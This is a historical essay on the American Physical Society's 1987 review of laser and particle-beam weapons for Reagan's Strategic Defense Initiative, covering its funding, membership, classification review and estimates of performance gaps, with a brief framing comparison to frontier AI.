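# Professional society reviews of contested weapons: the 1987 directed-energy study and the question of a similar review for frontier AI

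## The 1983 missile defense plan and the physicists' society

A professional society is an organization of people who work in one field, run by officers and a council they elect. It mostly publishes journals and holds meetings, but occasionally it also publishes a technical review, which assesses whether a technology can do what its backers claim and leaves aside what the government should do about it. In April 1987 the American Physical Society (APS) published such a review of laser and particle-beam weapons, which President Ronald Reagan's administration hoped to use against Soviet nuclear missiles. By then, physicists had argued in public for four years about whether the idea could work. The reviewers had access to secret information, and government officials decided how much of their text they could print. Claims about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given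 time, raise a similar difficulty because outsiders seldom know the systems as well as the companies that build them.

### What Reagan proposed

On 23 March 1983 Reagan gave a televised speech in defense of his military budget. Near the end, as Time's *Reagan for the Defense* recounted, he asked American scientists for the means to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". For three decades the United States had relied on deterrence, the threat to answer a Soviet nuclear attack with one of its own. Reagan wanted to know whether the country could instead destroy Soviet missiles in flight. In the prepared text, published by the Reagan Library (2020), he said that the work would probably take decades, that he would begin with research only, and that the research would respect the ABM Treaty, the 1972 agreement that severely limited missile defenses on both sides.

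The Pentagon then set up two studies. James Fletcher, a former head of NASA, led a team on the technology, and the analyst Fred Hoffman led one on nuclear strategy. In 1984 the Department of Defense created the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO) to run the research program that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which newspapers called Star Wars.

Officials disagreed about the purpose of the missile defense plan. Four days after Reagan's speech, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger said on television that he wanted a "thoroughly reliable and total" defense. *Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies* (1985), a report for Congress by the Office of Technology Assessment, concluded that protecting the whole population against a determined Soviet effort did not appear to be a goal of the program. The report inferred a longer-term plan from official statements. Researchers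 would look for defenses that cost less than the extra missiles needed to get past them, and the government would decide in the early or mid-1990s whether to develop them. The United States would then negotiate with the Soviet Union so that both sides put up defenses while cutting their missiles. Much of the later dispute over feasibility arose because people had different goals in mind.

### The flight of a missile and the weapons meant to stop it

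An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to travel between the Soviet Union and the United States, and engineers divide the flight into four phases. Ashton Carter, a physicist who decades later became Secretary of Defense, described them in a paper for Congress, *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space* (1984). His example was a Soviet missile with the engines of the American MX.

In the boost phase the missile's three stages burn for about three minutes and carry it to an altitude of roughly 200 kilometers. The Soviet SS-18, which burned liquid fuel, took about five minutes and climbed to 300 or 400 kilometers. In the post-boost phase a small maneuvering platform, the "bus", spends some 500 seconds releasing ten warheads one after another, each on its own path, along with decoys. Warheads and decoys coast through space in the midcourse phase, where a light decoy moves just as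 a heavy warhead does. The terminal phase begins when they reach the upper atmosphere, a little over two minutes before impact. Air drag slows the lighter decoys, so they can be told apart from the warheads, but the defender has very little time left and must cover the whole country.

The plan favored attacking missiles in the boost phase, when a burning rocket is large, fragile and hot enough to see from orbit, and still carries all its warheads and decoys together. In Carter's illustrative attack, 1,400 missiles each carry ten warheads, with nine midcourse decoys and one reentry decoy for every warhead. A defender would face 1,400 targets during boost but 154,000 objects afterward, of which 14,000 would be real warheads. Fletcher's team reasoned the same way in the Department of Defense's *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (1984), the unclassified summary of its findings, and put the defender's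 advantage from each booster destroyed at 100 to 1 or more.

The defender has only those few minutes, at the very start of the war, to hit missiles over enemy territory, perhaps all of them at once, so the choice of weapon mattered greatly. A kinetic-energy weapon, such as a homing projectile launched by a rocket or an electromagnetic gun, destroys its target by colliding with it. A directed-energy weapon damages its target with a laser or a beam of particles. A continuous laser heats the missile's skin until it fails or burns through. A pulsed laser can hit the skin with a sudden shock, and a beam of neutral particles passes through the skin and wrecks the components inside.

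The two families of weapons differ in speed. The Pentagon's glossary for the Fletcher summary used "hypervelocity" for guns that fire projectiles at 5 kilometers per second or more. At 5 kilometers per second, a projectile fired the instant a missile launches covers only 900 kilometers during a three-minute boost. A laser beam crosses 3,000 kilometers in a hundredth of a second. A satellite with a beam weapon could therefore engage one missile after another from much farther away, if somebody could build a beam intense enough to do damage at that distance. The physicists' 1987 review covered only directed-energy weapons.

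### Why scientists disagreed

Fletcher argued that the technology had advanced. His team of more than 50 scientists and engineers wrote that there had been no reliable way to intercept missiles in the boost phase twenty years earlier, but that several now existed, at least as concepts. They expected some of the critical problems to need ten to twenty years of research, and thought nobody could make an informed decision about building a system before the end of the decade. This was much less than the president had promised, but they concluded that the scientific community might indeed achieve what he had described.

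Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, supported the plan for a different reason. He said in April 1983 that a defense had to be very effective but not perfect, so long as it convinced an adversary that an attack would fail. Edward Teller, a leading developer of the hydrogen bomb, also supported missile defense but was impatient with the long research program. Physics Today (1987) reported that he endorsed a plan to deploy simpler, mostly ground-based defenses by the end of the decade and leave the space weapons for later.

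Charles Townes carried special weight among the doubters because he had shared a Nobel Prize for the work that led to the laser and often advised Weinberger. He called a perfect defense "quite impractical". Henry Kendall, an MIT physicist, spoke for a panel of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group critical of the program. He objected that the Soviets could develop countermeasures. According to Time's *A panel shoots down Star Wars*, the panel thought that Soviet engineers could cut a booster's burn time from five minutes to as little as 40 seconds, and that up to 60 million Americans could die even if only 5 percent of the missiles got through.

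Townes and Keyworth do not contradict each other, because Townes rejected a perfect shield and Keyworth defended an imperfect one. Carter judged the two aims separately. He defined a "near-perfect" defense generously, as one that let through 100 megatons, about 1 percent of the Soviet arsenal, and called the prospect of achieving it extremely remote. For a modest aim, such as helping some American missile silos survive a first strike, he thought that older kinds of interceptor might be good enough and that nobody yet knew whether beam weapons would do better.

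But there was a real technical dispute underneath, about what happens when the other side reacts. Fletcher's team calculated that three layers of defense that each let 10 percent through would together let through 0.1 percent. Against the largest attack they considered, over 30,000 warheads, that would leave about 30. Carter thought this kind of calculation was misleading because the share that leaks through a layer usually rises with the size of the attack, and the layers depend on one another. If a midcourse layer has interceptors for a quarter of the attack and the boost-phase layer lets through half, the midcourse layer cannot maintain its interception rate.

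He also tried the cost test. Suppose a laser satellite needs 1.7 seconds to destroy a booster and has 200 seconds to work in. It can destroy about 120. But satellites circle the Earth, so for every one above the Soviet missile fields the United States needs 32 in orbit. If the Soviet Union then builds 1,000 small missiles in one region, at a cost of $10 to $20 billion, the defender must add

1,000 × 32 / 120 ≈ 270 laser satellites.

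To break even, each would have to cost no more than about $37 to $74 million, including launch and upkeep. Carter thought the defense would not break even, although he assumed a laser much better than any that existed. His numbers are illustrative, and a faster laser or a more spread-out missile force would improve them for the defender.

Weinberger had answered the skeptics by recalling that Admiral William Leahy told Truman the atomic bomb would never go off, and that Vannevar Bush doubted anyone could build an intercontinental missile. Carter replied that the bomb and the moon landing had to overcome only nature, not an opponent who could adapt. Fletcher's team also recognized this, but pointed out that countermeasures have drawbacks. A missile with a hardened skin, for example, carries less or flies less far. The two sides disagreed about how large these losses would be. Carter cited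 studies for the Pentagon in which a missile the size of the MX gave up a quarter of its payload and burned out in under a minute.

Carter had full access to classified material but thought he could give an adequate picture without it, because the physics was well known and the weapons were too far from having a design for secret details to matter. The public could not check that judgment, however, and most people with access to the classified material worked for the government or its contractors.

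### The American Physical Society

The American Physical Society, founded in 1899, had tens of thousands of members by the 1980s, in universities, companies and government laboratories. Members were on both sides of the argument over SDI, and some earned their living from the program. A Council governs the society, and a standing committee, the Panel on Public Affairs, advises on questions that involve both physics and public policy.

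The society had already reviewed one contested technology. In 1974 and 1975, a group of a dozen physicists, chemists and engineers under Harold Lewis, of the University of California, Santa Barbara, spent a year studying the safety of the standard American nuclear power reactor. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear reactor safety*, three physicists (Wolfgang Panofsky, Hans Bethe and Victor Weisskopf) oversaw and reviewed the work on the Council's behalf. The group kept to technical questions and left aside matters such as waste disposal. It saw no reason for substantial short-term concern, but it found that a major accident would probably harm more people than experts had supposed. It also had no confidence in the absolute probabilities that government analysts were calculating for rare accidents.

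The society accepted the report, presented it on 28 April 1975 and printed it in full in one of its journals. The next day, according to Physics Today's *Reactor study captures interest in diverse sectors*, some 50 to 60 members of Congress and their staff came to a briefing, and Senator Henry Jackson asked the two responsible agencies to answer the recommendations. Some critics of nuclear power misread the report as an attack on the government's main reactor-safety study, which the group had not set out to review. Like the reactor study, the weapons study addressed a narrow technical question, had a working group overseen by a separate committee of senior physicists, and was released under the Council's authority. Charles Hebel of Xerox, a member of the reactor group, was vice chairman of the Panel on Public Affairs when the weapons study began.

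### Four kinds of expert body

By 1984 several bodies were ready to tell Congress or the public whether missile defense could work. Four questions help to tell them apart: who asks for the study, who pays, who picks the members, and who controls publication.

| | Who asks | Who pays | Who picks the members | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government panel (Fletcher, 1983) | The president | Department of Defense | Department of Defense | Department of Defense; full reports secret, summary public |
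| Congressional office (Office of Technology Assessment) | Mostly committees of Congress | Congress | The office's staff | Its director and a board of twelve legislators |
| National academy | Usually a government agency | Usually the agency that asks | The academy | The academy |
| Professional society (APS, 1975) | The society | Outside sponsors | The society | The society's Council |

A fifth condition applies throughout the last column. Any organization that works with secret information needs the government's permission to publish.

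The Fletcher panel depended on the Pentagon at every step. Many of its members worked at weapons laboratories or at companies such as Hughes Aircraft, Raytheon and Science Applications, which knew the technology and could hope for contracts from a large program. This dependence doesn't make the panel's engineering wrong, but it meant that readers of the optimistic summary could not see the secret reports behind it.

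The Office of Technology Assessment, a staff of scientists and analysts who worked for Congress, had a wider circle of advisers. Its 1985 panel on missile defense included Richard Garwin, who had worked on the 1975 reactor study, along with industry executives and retired officers. At least six members had also served on the Fletcher study, which suggests that few people knew the subject well. *Reassessing the Office of Technology* (Warner, 1984), a critique for the conservative Heritage Foundation, also accused the office of bias, objecting that Carter's sympathies were known when it hired him. The office's board never reviewed Carter's paper, because the rules required its approval only for full reports, and the contract cost $29,700, just under the $30,000 that the director could spend alone. The Defense Department formally asked the office to withdraw the paper, citing "numerous errors".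 Warner also complained that the paper had received only an informal secrecy check. The office had to send the text of a later report on SDI to the Pentagon for clearance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Catastrophic Failure*.

The National Academy of Sciences is easy to confuse with a professional society because both are private bodies of scientists. The front matter of its *Making Sense of Ballistic Missile Defense* (2012) describes the Academy as self-perpetuating, meaning that existing members elect new ones. Congress chartered it in 1863, and it mostly answers questions from the government. For example, the Los Angeles Times' *Space Power Not Adequate for SDI, U.S. Report Says* (1989) notes that the Pentagon requested the Academy's study of electrical power for SDI satellites and that a former president of the aerospace company Grumman led it. The panel still found existing power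 sources grossly inadequate, which shows that a study requested by the government and led by a former industry executive can reach an unfavorable conclusion.

A society like the APS differs most on the first test. Anyone who works in the field can join, and the Council can take up a question that no official has asked. Its weak point is funding. The Atomic Energy Commission and the National Science Foundation jointly paid for the 1975 study, which judged the Commission's own safety research. The society could publish freely in 1975, when it needed no classified information. In November 1983 the Council authorized a study of directed-energy weapons and hoped to give the study group access to classified information. *Executive Summary and Major Conclusions* (Physics Today, 1987) opens with the reason for the study, which was that scientists had been unable to agree since Reagan's speech.

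## How the study was commissioned, staffed and cleared for release

The Council authorized the study on 20 November 1983, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Finding Aid to the Records of the American Physical Society* (2004), and the society released the report almost three and a half years later. The technical work took about a year and a half. The society spent the rest of the time finding members, arranging access to secret material and, at the end, waiting for the government's permission to publish.

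### Official support and private money

Within weeks, on 12 December 1983, Richard DeLauer, the Under Secretary of Defense who directed the Pentagon's research, wrote to Charles Hebel at the society's Panel on Public Affairs to endorse an independent and impartial study. His reason, quoted by Lubkin (1987) in *APS releases report on directed-energy weapons*, was that such a study "could be highly beneficial in coalescing scientific opinion in fulfillment of the President's aims." DeLauer seems to have expected physicists to support the program once a respected group had examined it properly, though he may simply have wanted the dispute to end. Either way, the letter helped the society, because only the government could give access to its files.

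By June 1985 Keyworth and Lieutenant General James Abrahamson, the director of SDIO, had promised to cooperate too. Keyworth also offered to seek money from federal agencies, but the study went ahead without any. Two private foundations, the Carnegie Corporation and the John D. and Catherine MacArthur Foundation, gave $200,000 each, and the society paid the rest. This avoided a conflict of interest like the one in the funding of the 1975 reactor study. The Pentagon still had power over the weapons study because it controlled the classified information.

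In its grant proposal to the foundations, part of which Physics Today (1987) printed, the society promised that the group would cover the characteristics and effects of X-ray lasers but would not evaluate the small nuclear explosions that would power them. The group went a little further. A subcommittee reviewed progress on X-ray lasers, and the group reported that one driven by a nuclear explosion had been demonstrated, but that nobody had yet proved it could become a useful weapon.

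### The members

The Council originally hoped for an unclassified report by the fall of 1985, but the society did not have a study group until November 1984, and the group first met in New York in February 1985. Two laser specialists, Nicolaas Bloembergen of Harvard and Kumar Patel of AT&T Bell Laboratories, co-chaired the group. Bloembergen had won a share of the 1981 Nobel Prize in Physics for helping develop laser spectroscopy, the use of lasers to study matter. Patel had invented the carbon dioxide laser. The title page, reprinted in the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization's *Perspectives On The American Physical Society Directed Energy Report* (1987), lists 17 people, including a principal consultant and an executive officer.

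| Employer | Members of the study group |
|---|---|
| Universities (9) | Bloembergen (Harvard), Hertzberg (Washington), Marshall (Columbia), Morrow (MIT), Salpeter (Cornell), Sullivan (Illinois), Wyant (Arizona), Yariv (Caltech), Zare (Stanford) |
| Armed forces (2) | Avizonis (Air Force Weapons Laboratory), Johnson (US Military Academy) |
| National laboratories (3) | Clem and Miller (Sandia), Sessler (Lawrence Berkeley) |
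| Companies (3) | Patel (AT&T Bell Laboratories), Glass (KMS Fusion, consultant), Hebel (Xerox, executive officer) |

Just over half the group came from universities. At least three members came from laboratories with a direct professional interest in weapons research, namely Sandia, which engineers nuclear weapons, and the Air Force Weapons Laboratory, which worked on military lasers. Much of the country's knowledge of high-power beams was in such laboratories, and without their people the group would have had more trouble understanding what it was shown.

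The members disagreed about SDI, including two who signed the same technical report. One wrote an article, included in the SDIO packet, that was published in Albuquerque under the headline "Physicist Confident of SDI Technology". The other, Thomas Marshall, said in the fall of 1986 that a lot of the program could benefit from "staying in the lab for 10 years", according to Cohen's *Classified SDI Report Revised for Publication* in the Harvard Crimson.

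A separate review committee of six senior physicists advised the Council. George Pake, the vice president for research at Xerox, led it. The other members were Michael May of the Livermore weapons laboratory, Wolfgang Panofsky, Arthur Schawlow, Charles Townes and Herbert York. Panofsky had done the same job for the reactor study, and Townes had already called a perfect defense impractical. The people involved were closely connected. Schawlow had shared the Nobel Prize with Bloembergen, and Hebel, the study's executive officer, worked at the same company as Pake. Critics later objected to how the committee had reviewed the report.

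### What the group received and what it owed

The group had access to classified information and a great deal of help from government agencies, national laboratories and contractors. Cohen described its members as the first independent scientists to see the Defense Department's confidential documents about SDI. In return they agreed to let the government read their report before publication.

Access let the study group test what the program was planning. For example, *Debate on APS Directed-Energy Weapons Study* (Canavan, Bloembergen and Patel, 1987) includes a later dispute over the distance from which a laser satellite would fire. Gregory Canavan, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, thought about 1,000 kilometers was reasonable. Bloembergen and Patel replied that most of the people who briefed the group had put the satellites at an altitude of about 1,000 kilometers, which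 means firing from about 2,000. Canavan also argued for many small lasers on the ground. Bloembergen and Patel answered that SDIO's system designers had dropped the idea and that nobody had presented a detailed version to the group.

The study group depended on what its hosts chose to present, so its members might never have heard of a promising design if the briefers left it out. Once the members had seen secret documents, officials also had a say over everything the members wrote on the subject, including things they could have worked out without those documents.

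The society had asked for an unclassified report that would give physicists and the interested public the basic facts about these weapons. The study's members had seen classified material, so they had to write a report that did not reveal it, and the government had to decide whether they had done so.

### Seven months of classification review

The group finished a draft in June 1986. Pake's committee wanted a more polished text before any official checked it for classified information, so the group kept revising it. On 25 September it sent Abrahamson more than 800 double-spaced pages with over 100 figures and tables. The group believed that the text contained nothing classified. The society planned to print it in the January issue of its journal *Reviews of Modern Physics*.

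In December SDIO told the group that it considered roughly half of the report classified, a surprising disagreement between people who had all worked with the same secret material. Bloembergen and Patel said afterward that SDIO's classification requirements had changed during the seven-month review, which may partly explain the disagreement.

Just before Christmas the group met SDIO officials and went through the report paragraph by paragraph to find the offending items. Each member then rewrote some of the sections, in many places replacing the original passage with their own calculations or references to published work. Nobody can publish a number taken from a secret test report, but officials may accept much the same number if a physicist can derive it from ordinary physics or cite a magazine that has already printed it.

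The published report doesn't mark which passages the authors replaced, but it has plenty of material of this kind. For the power of one type of chemical laser the group cited the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, and for the strength of mirror coatings it relied on conversations with commercial suppliers. Some of the calculations are simple enough to redo. The group estimated, for instance, how many ground-based lasers the country would need so that clouds did not block all of them at once. Five sites with independent weather would give a 99.7 percent chance that at least one had a clear sky, and seven would give 99.97 percent. If clouds block any one site for a fraction *q* of the time, then

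*q*⁵ = 0.003, so *q* ≈ 0.31, and 1 − *q*⁷ ≈ 0.9997.

The two figures agree, and a meteorologist could check whether a good site is cloudy about 31 percent of the time. None of this requires a security clearance. The weakness of the method is that published figures can lag behind secret ones, which contributed to an error about laser power in the first printing.

The authors thought the revision had gone well. They sent the new text to Washington on 15 January 1987 and, according to Cohen, called the changes minor and mostly technical. Marshall said the document was the same and had just been "cleaned up". At the end of January, Louis Marquet of SDIO told a physics meeting in San Francisco that the report would probably appear in a couple of weeks.

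The text went to lawyers and classification officials at SDIO, the State Department, the Department of Energy, the three military services and the Office of the Secretary of Defense, including its public information staff. The services' review alone took at least a month. One member of the group told Lubkin that nobody wants to read an 800-page report, and credited some of the SDIO staff with pushing the bureaucracy hard.

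On 21 March Patel received a cut version of the report. He, the study group and the review committee all found it unacceptable because they considered the missing portions crucial to the report's integrity. Patel negotiated with SDIO and the Office of the Secretary of Defense, and they restored some of the material. On 10 April officials asked him for a few last changes and deletions, and then SDIO's directed-energy office cleared the report for release.

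The next day the Crimson carried a very different account of the delay. In *Weinberger's Office Delays SDI Report*, Yoo reported that several members accused Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger of holding up the report for political reasons. They said his office had judged parts of it "problematic and unpublishable" only a week after the department's security experts had cleared it. One member thought Weinberger did not want bad news to come out while Congress was deciding the SDI budget. An SDI spokesman denied this. The members also told Yoo that Abrahamson had written to Weinberger's office to urge publication.

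The charge is hard to assess because the accusers were anonymous and were guessing at other people's motives. If the security experts really had already approved the text, a second round of security objections does look suspicious. But seven offices were reading a very long document, which would be slow even with good will on all sides, and the clearance came through on the same day that the members complained. There is better evidence that SDIO, the office with the most to lose from an unfavorable report, worked to get it published once the text had been revised.

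Typesetters at the American Institute of Physics rushed the report into print while photocopies went to Pake's committee for a last review and to the Council for approval. On the evening of 22 April, four of the authors summarized it for about 200 physicists at the society's spring meeting near Washington. Patel told them that the study had taken 21 months, "the gestation period of an elephant". He was evidently counting from the summer of 1985, after Keyworth and Abrahamson promised their help, since the group first met five months before that. The society released the report on 23 April. A preprint of more than 400 pages cost members $50 and most other people $200.

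### Pake's assurance

Pake's committee sent the report to the Council on 20 April with a letter that explained what the security review had removed. Pake called the deletions "small but significant". He wrote that they affected a minuscule fraction of the report and that the only significant loss was detail about some of the countermeasures available to the attacker.

A month earlier the authors had thought the deletions threatened the integrity of the report. Officials had since restored some of the material, so Pake was not necessarily contradicting them, but readers could not tell how much of what the authors had considered crucial was still missing. The government had removed detail about countermeasures, the main point of disagreement between Carter and Fletcher's team and the part of the argument where the public most needed detail. The published report still has sections on faster-burning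 missiles, heat shields and decoys, and a whole chapter on whether the defender's satellites could survive an attack.

Pake ended by assuring readers that, because the group had seen classified information, its basic conclusions "will not be invalidated by any existing information not available to the public". Until then, a supporter of SDI could tell any outside critic that he would think differently if he knew the classified information.

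The assurance holds only if the group saw everything that mattered, and neither Pake nor the reader could be sure of that. People who run secret programs generally show visitors what they think the visitors need, and visitors can't ask about a project that nobody has mentioned. In the same letter, Pake conceded that the group could not realistically have evaluated how well the research program was being run, partly because it was classified. He evidently thought the group had enough access to judge the physics of the weapons but not the management of the program. That is reasonable, but it makes "any existing information" sound rather too strong.

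The assurance is believable mostly because the gaps that the group reported were so large. It estimated that every candidate weapon needed to improve by a factor of 100 or more in power and beam quality. If a secret test had done five times better than the public record, a weapon that was short by a factor of 100 would still be short by a factor of 20. Only a hidden government breakthrough would have overturned that conclusion. Avizonis, Clem and Miller, along with May on the review committee, worked at laboratories where they might have heard of one. All four had reason to object if they knew that the report was badly wrong. A reader has to trust that they would have known and would have spoken up, though secrecy rules would have kept them from explaining why.

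The assurance is worth less for the group's estimate that an informed decision about these weapons would take a decade or more of research, because that was a judgment about the pace of future work. In its May 1987 packet, the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO) called the body of the report valuable and was encouraged that the report raised basically no new issues, but objected that the group had given no analysis to justify its timeline. SDIO presented its own schedules for particular weapons in a classified briefing. Pake's letter could not settle this dispute for the public, who had to weigh the physicists' claim that the secrets didn't matter against an official answer they could see only in part.

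Pake also noted that the group had not tried to estimate costs or analyze numerically how the separate parts would work together as one system, because too little was known about the hardware. He expected problems of "unprecedented complexity" in combining them. He added that SDIO had shifted its short-term plans toward kinetic-energy weapons during the study, but the society had not asked the group to examine those.

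### The Office of Technology Assessment's turn

A year later the Office of Technology Assessment went through a similar review and fared worse. Congress had asked it for a comprehensive classified study of SDI, including whether the system could survive an attack, and an unclassified version. According to the preface to its *SDI* (1988), the office delivered the classified study at the end of August 1987 and then tried to agree with the Defense Department on what it could publish. It found that the wheels of bureaucracy turned very slowly, "when they turned at all". SDIO stepped in at the end of November, and its staff helped the office revise the whole report until both considered it unclassified. By the end of March 1988 the Defense Department had accepted everything except the last three chapters.

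Those three chapters covered countermeasures and attacks on the defense itself. The Office of Technology Assessment printed only their tables of contents and put their main conclusions in the report's opening summary, without the supporting analysis.

The Los Angeles Times complained in an editorial that the Pentagon had withheld the report for nearly a year, until the Washington Post printed a summary in April 1988. By the office's dates, the dispute lasted about seven months and the partial agreement came before the leak, so the Post can't have forced it. The physicists had waited about six and a half months for clearance. In both cases SDIO helped, other parts of the Defense Department objected, and the deleted material was about countermeasures.

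The physicists, however, lost some detail while the congressional office lost whole chapters, which may be partly because they had promised different kinds of report. The office had already given Congress a classified version, so legislators with clearances could read the full analysis even if the public version was cut. The society had asked only for an unclassified report, so no reader would see anything officials removed. That gave the physicists a strong reason to reject the March version, and the government could hardly release the report without them.

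The office argued that the missing chapters contained nothing an adversary didn't already know and that withholding them stifled public debate. The office had a stake in the dispute, and outsiders could not read the chapters to check its claim. But the physicists' report is evidence in its favor. In April 1987 the same department had cleared a chapter in which the study group discussed clouds of pellets, nuclear anti-satellite weapons and space mines as threats to a missile defense, and maneuvering, decoys and hardening as ways to protect its satellites. The office's chapters may have been more specific, but the department had already accepted that people could discuss these subjects usefully in public without revealing secrets. Clem, Sullivan and May would have been well placed to notice this, because they had worked on the physicists' study, as authors or reviewers, and also sat on the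 office's advisory panel.

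## What the study group found

*Report to the APS of the Study Group on Science and Technology* (Bloembergen, Patel, Avizonis and colleagues, 1987) opens with a summary and 26 numbered conclusions. The group wrote that nobody yet had enough information to say whether beam weapons could reach the performance that missile defense demanded. At a press conference on 23 April, Patel explained that the group had not said whether the system would work because "we don't know what 'it' is and what 'works' means." The group could still calculate how well a weapon would have to perform and compare that with the best machine anyone had built.

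### Working backward from the missile

The group first asked how much energy a beam must put on each square centimeter of a missile to destroy it, how far away the missile would be, and how much of the beam the air and the mirrors would absorb or scatter on the way. From the answers, it calculated how bright the beam must be. It then looked up the best published test of each kind of weapon and expressed how far it fell short in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. *APS releases report on directed-energy weapons* reprints a passage from the study's first chapter in which the group calls this shortfall the main thrust of its conclusions.

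The size of the shortfall depends on what the weapons are meant to do. The group mostly assumed the hardest task, protecting the whole country, including cities, by destroying a large share of Soviet missiles in the boost phase. It acknowledged that a more modest defense, such as one that helped protect missile silos, would require less. It also assumed that the opponent had adapted. In their debate with Gregory Canavan, published as Canavan and colleagues, the co-chairs explained that their power requirements were for missiles with one gram of protective material per square centimeter of skin.

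Orders of magnitude are a crude measure, but they suit a problem in which nobody knows the inputs well. If a laser is 10,000 times too weak, a factor-of-two error about the missile's skin hardly matters. The group also thought that closing a gap of several orders of magnitude, unlike a small one, would probably require many new discoveries and inventions. Richard Zare, the group's member from Stanford, compared the task to scaling up a car by a factor of a thousand, which could mean its weight, volume or speed. He said, "You may have to rethink the whole thing."

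### Brightness, and one laser worked through

A laser beam spreads as it travels, even in empty space, because light is a wave. The angle of the spread is roughly the wavelength divided by the diameter of the mirror that sends the beam out, so a wide mirror or a short wavelength keeps the beam narrow. Brightness is the beam's power divided by the solid angle into which it spreads. Leaving out a constant that depends on the shape of the beam,

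brightness ≈ power × (mirror diameter)² / (wavelength)²

intensity on target ≈ brightness / (distance)²

Both sides in the debate with Canavan discussed a chemical laser with a power of 20 megawatts, and Canavan gave it a 10-meter mirror and a wavelength of 2.7 micrometers. Its brightness would be

20,000,000 W × (10 m)² / (0.0000027 m)² ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁰ watts per steradian,

where the steradian is the standard unit of solid angle. At 2,000 kilometers the beam would cover a patch about half a meter across and put about 7 kilowatts on each square centimeter. Suppose that the missile fails after it absorbs 10 kilojoules per square centimeter, a round figure chosen for illustration. The laser would need about 1.5 seconds. The table compares it with the weaker lasers that existed.

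| Laser power | Intensity at 2,000 km | Time to destroy one missile | Missiles destroyed in a three-minute boost phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 megawatts (the requirement) | 6.9 kW/cm² | 1.5 seconds | about 120 |
| 1 megawatt (best test, in the corrected report) | 0.34 kW/cm² | 29 seconds | 6 |
| 0.2 megawatts (best test, in the April 1987 text) | 0.07 kW/cm² | 146 seconds | 1 |

These figures overstate how well all three lasers would perform, because they are calculated for a perfect beam, a missile that absorbs all of the beam's power, and a mirror that moves between targets instantly.

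Amnon Yariv, a Caltech laser specialist who served on the study group, did a similar calculation for a general audience in *Star Wars Technology* (Yariv 1988). He reported that laboratory tests had shown that burning through a missile's skin takes roughly 30 kilowatts per square centimeter for one second. He also took the area of the beam's spot to be about three times what the formula above gives. He concluded that a laser with a wavelength of one micrometer and a 10-meter mirror would need roughly 30 megawatts, which his formula gives for a distance of about 1,800 kilometers.

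By Yariv's standard, the 20-megawatt chemical laser would need about 14 seconds per missile and would destroy only about 13 in three minutes. Two reasonable sets of assumptions therefore give results that differ by a factor of nine. The finding of a large gap still holds, but physicists had a lot of room to argue about any single number.

The group thought that two newer types of laser had more promise than chemical lasers, although chemical lasers had come closest to the required power. It preferred the newer types because they had shorter wavelengths, and in the formulas brightness is inversely proportional to the square of the wavelength. With the same power and mirror, a laser at one micrometer is about seven times as bright as a chemical laser, and an ultraviolet laser at a quarter of a micrometer is more than 100 times as bright, at least in empty space.

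### The gaps, weapon by weapon

| Weapon | Best result the group cited | What missile defense needed | Stated gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical laser (hydrogen or deuterium fluoride) | Over 0.2 megawatts, continuous; later corrected to over 1 megawatt | About 20 megawatts | At least 100; later corrected to 20 |
| Chemical laser (atomic iodine) | 5 kilowatts, continuous | About 500 megawatts, to judge from the stated gap | At least 100,000 |
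| Excimer laser | 10 kilojoules in one pulse | At least 100 megajoules, preferably ten times a second | At least 10,000 |
| Free-electron laser | Peak of about 1 megawatt at 1 micrometer | Average of at least 1 gigawatt, with peaks of 100 to 1,000 gigawatts | No single figure; the peaks differ by 100,000 to 1 million |
| X-ray laser | One demonstrated with a nuclear explosion | Unknown | No figure |
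| Neutral particle beam | The necessary current, at about a hundredth of the voltage | Over 100 milliamperes at a few hundred million volts | About 100 in voltage and about 100 in the share of time the machine can run |

The editors' introduction to the excerpts in The Scientist's *APS* (1987) summarized the shortfalls as factors of 100 to 1 million or more. Yariv put the free-electron laser at the far end of that range, short by a factor of 1 million.

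A chemical laser mixes streams of reacting gases, which form molecules that give off infrared light. The group's summary cited published reports of more than 200 kilowatts from these lasers, but critics soon pointed out that the main body of the report gave a higher figure, and the group corrected the summary. The group still expected the design to be hard to scale up. Air absorbs the hydrogen fluoride laser's light, so that laser has to work in orbit, where its exhaust and vibration would disturb its aim. The iodine laser could work from the ground, which may be why its gap in power is so much bigger, since a ground-based laser has to send its beam a long way. The group estimated that a ground-based laser would need about a gigawatt.

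In Yariv's account, the beam would go up to a relay mirror 36,000 kilometers above the Earth, down to a "fighting mirror" in a lower orbit, and from there to the missile. He noted that a gigawatt is about what one reactor at the San Onofre nuclear power plant produced, although the laser would need it for only about one minute, and three at most.

The excimer laser was a candidate for this role. It uses electrons to excite a gas mixture, such as one containing krypton and fluorine, forming short-lived molecules that emit pulses of ultraviolet light. Assuming that three-quarters of each pulse would be lost on the way to the target, the group estimated that the weapon would need 100 megajoules, 10,000 times what a single laser had produced. It thought combining many smaller lasers might close the gap, but nobody had yet made a large number of them work in step.

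A free-electron laser sends a beam of electrons through a row of magnets, which make the electrons wiggle and emit radiation. Experimenters had reached peaks of about a gigawatt, but at a wavelength of 8 millimeters, which was thousands of times too long. At one micrometer they had reached about a megawatt. The group thought raising the power would be harder than ordinary scaling up, because the high-power design relied on effects that had been worked out only in theory.

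The group gave no number for the X-ray laser. The nuclear explosion that powers the laser would also destroy it, and the atmosphere stops its rays below about 80 kilometers. Its advantage is that a bomb is light for the energy it releases, so a submarine could launch the laser on a fast rocket when an attack began.

The Earth's magnetic field bends a beam of charged particles, so a neutral-particle-beam weapon accelerates hydrogen atoms that carry an extra electron and strips the electron off at the end. To wreck the structure of a missile, the beam would have to deliver about one coulomb of particles, such as 100 milliamperes for 10 seconds. Existing accelerators could produce either the energy or the current, but not both at once. Damaging the electronics would take much less, but the defender might not be able to tell whether it had worked. The beam is also useless below about 120 kilometers,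 because collisions with air turn its atoms back into charged particles. Yariv thought that the Soviets could build a missile that finished its boost at about 80 kilometers, out of the beam's reach, though the bus carrying its warheads would then climb into range.

The group also looked at electron beams, which need a laser to clear a path through the thin upper air. Experimenters had guided a beam this way over 95 meters, but it would have to travel more than 1,000 kilometers to destroy missiles.

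### Mirrors, aim and power

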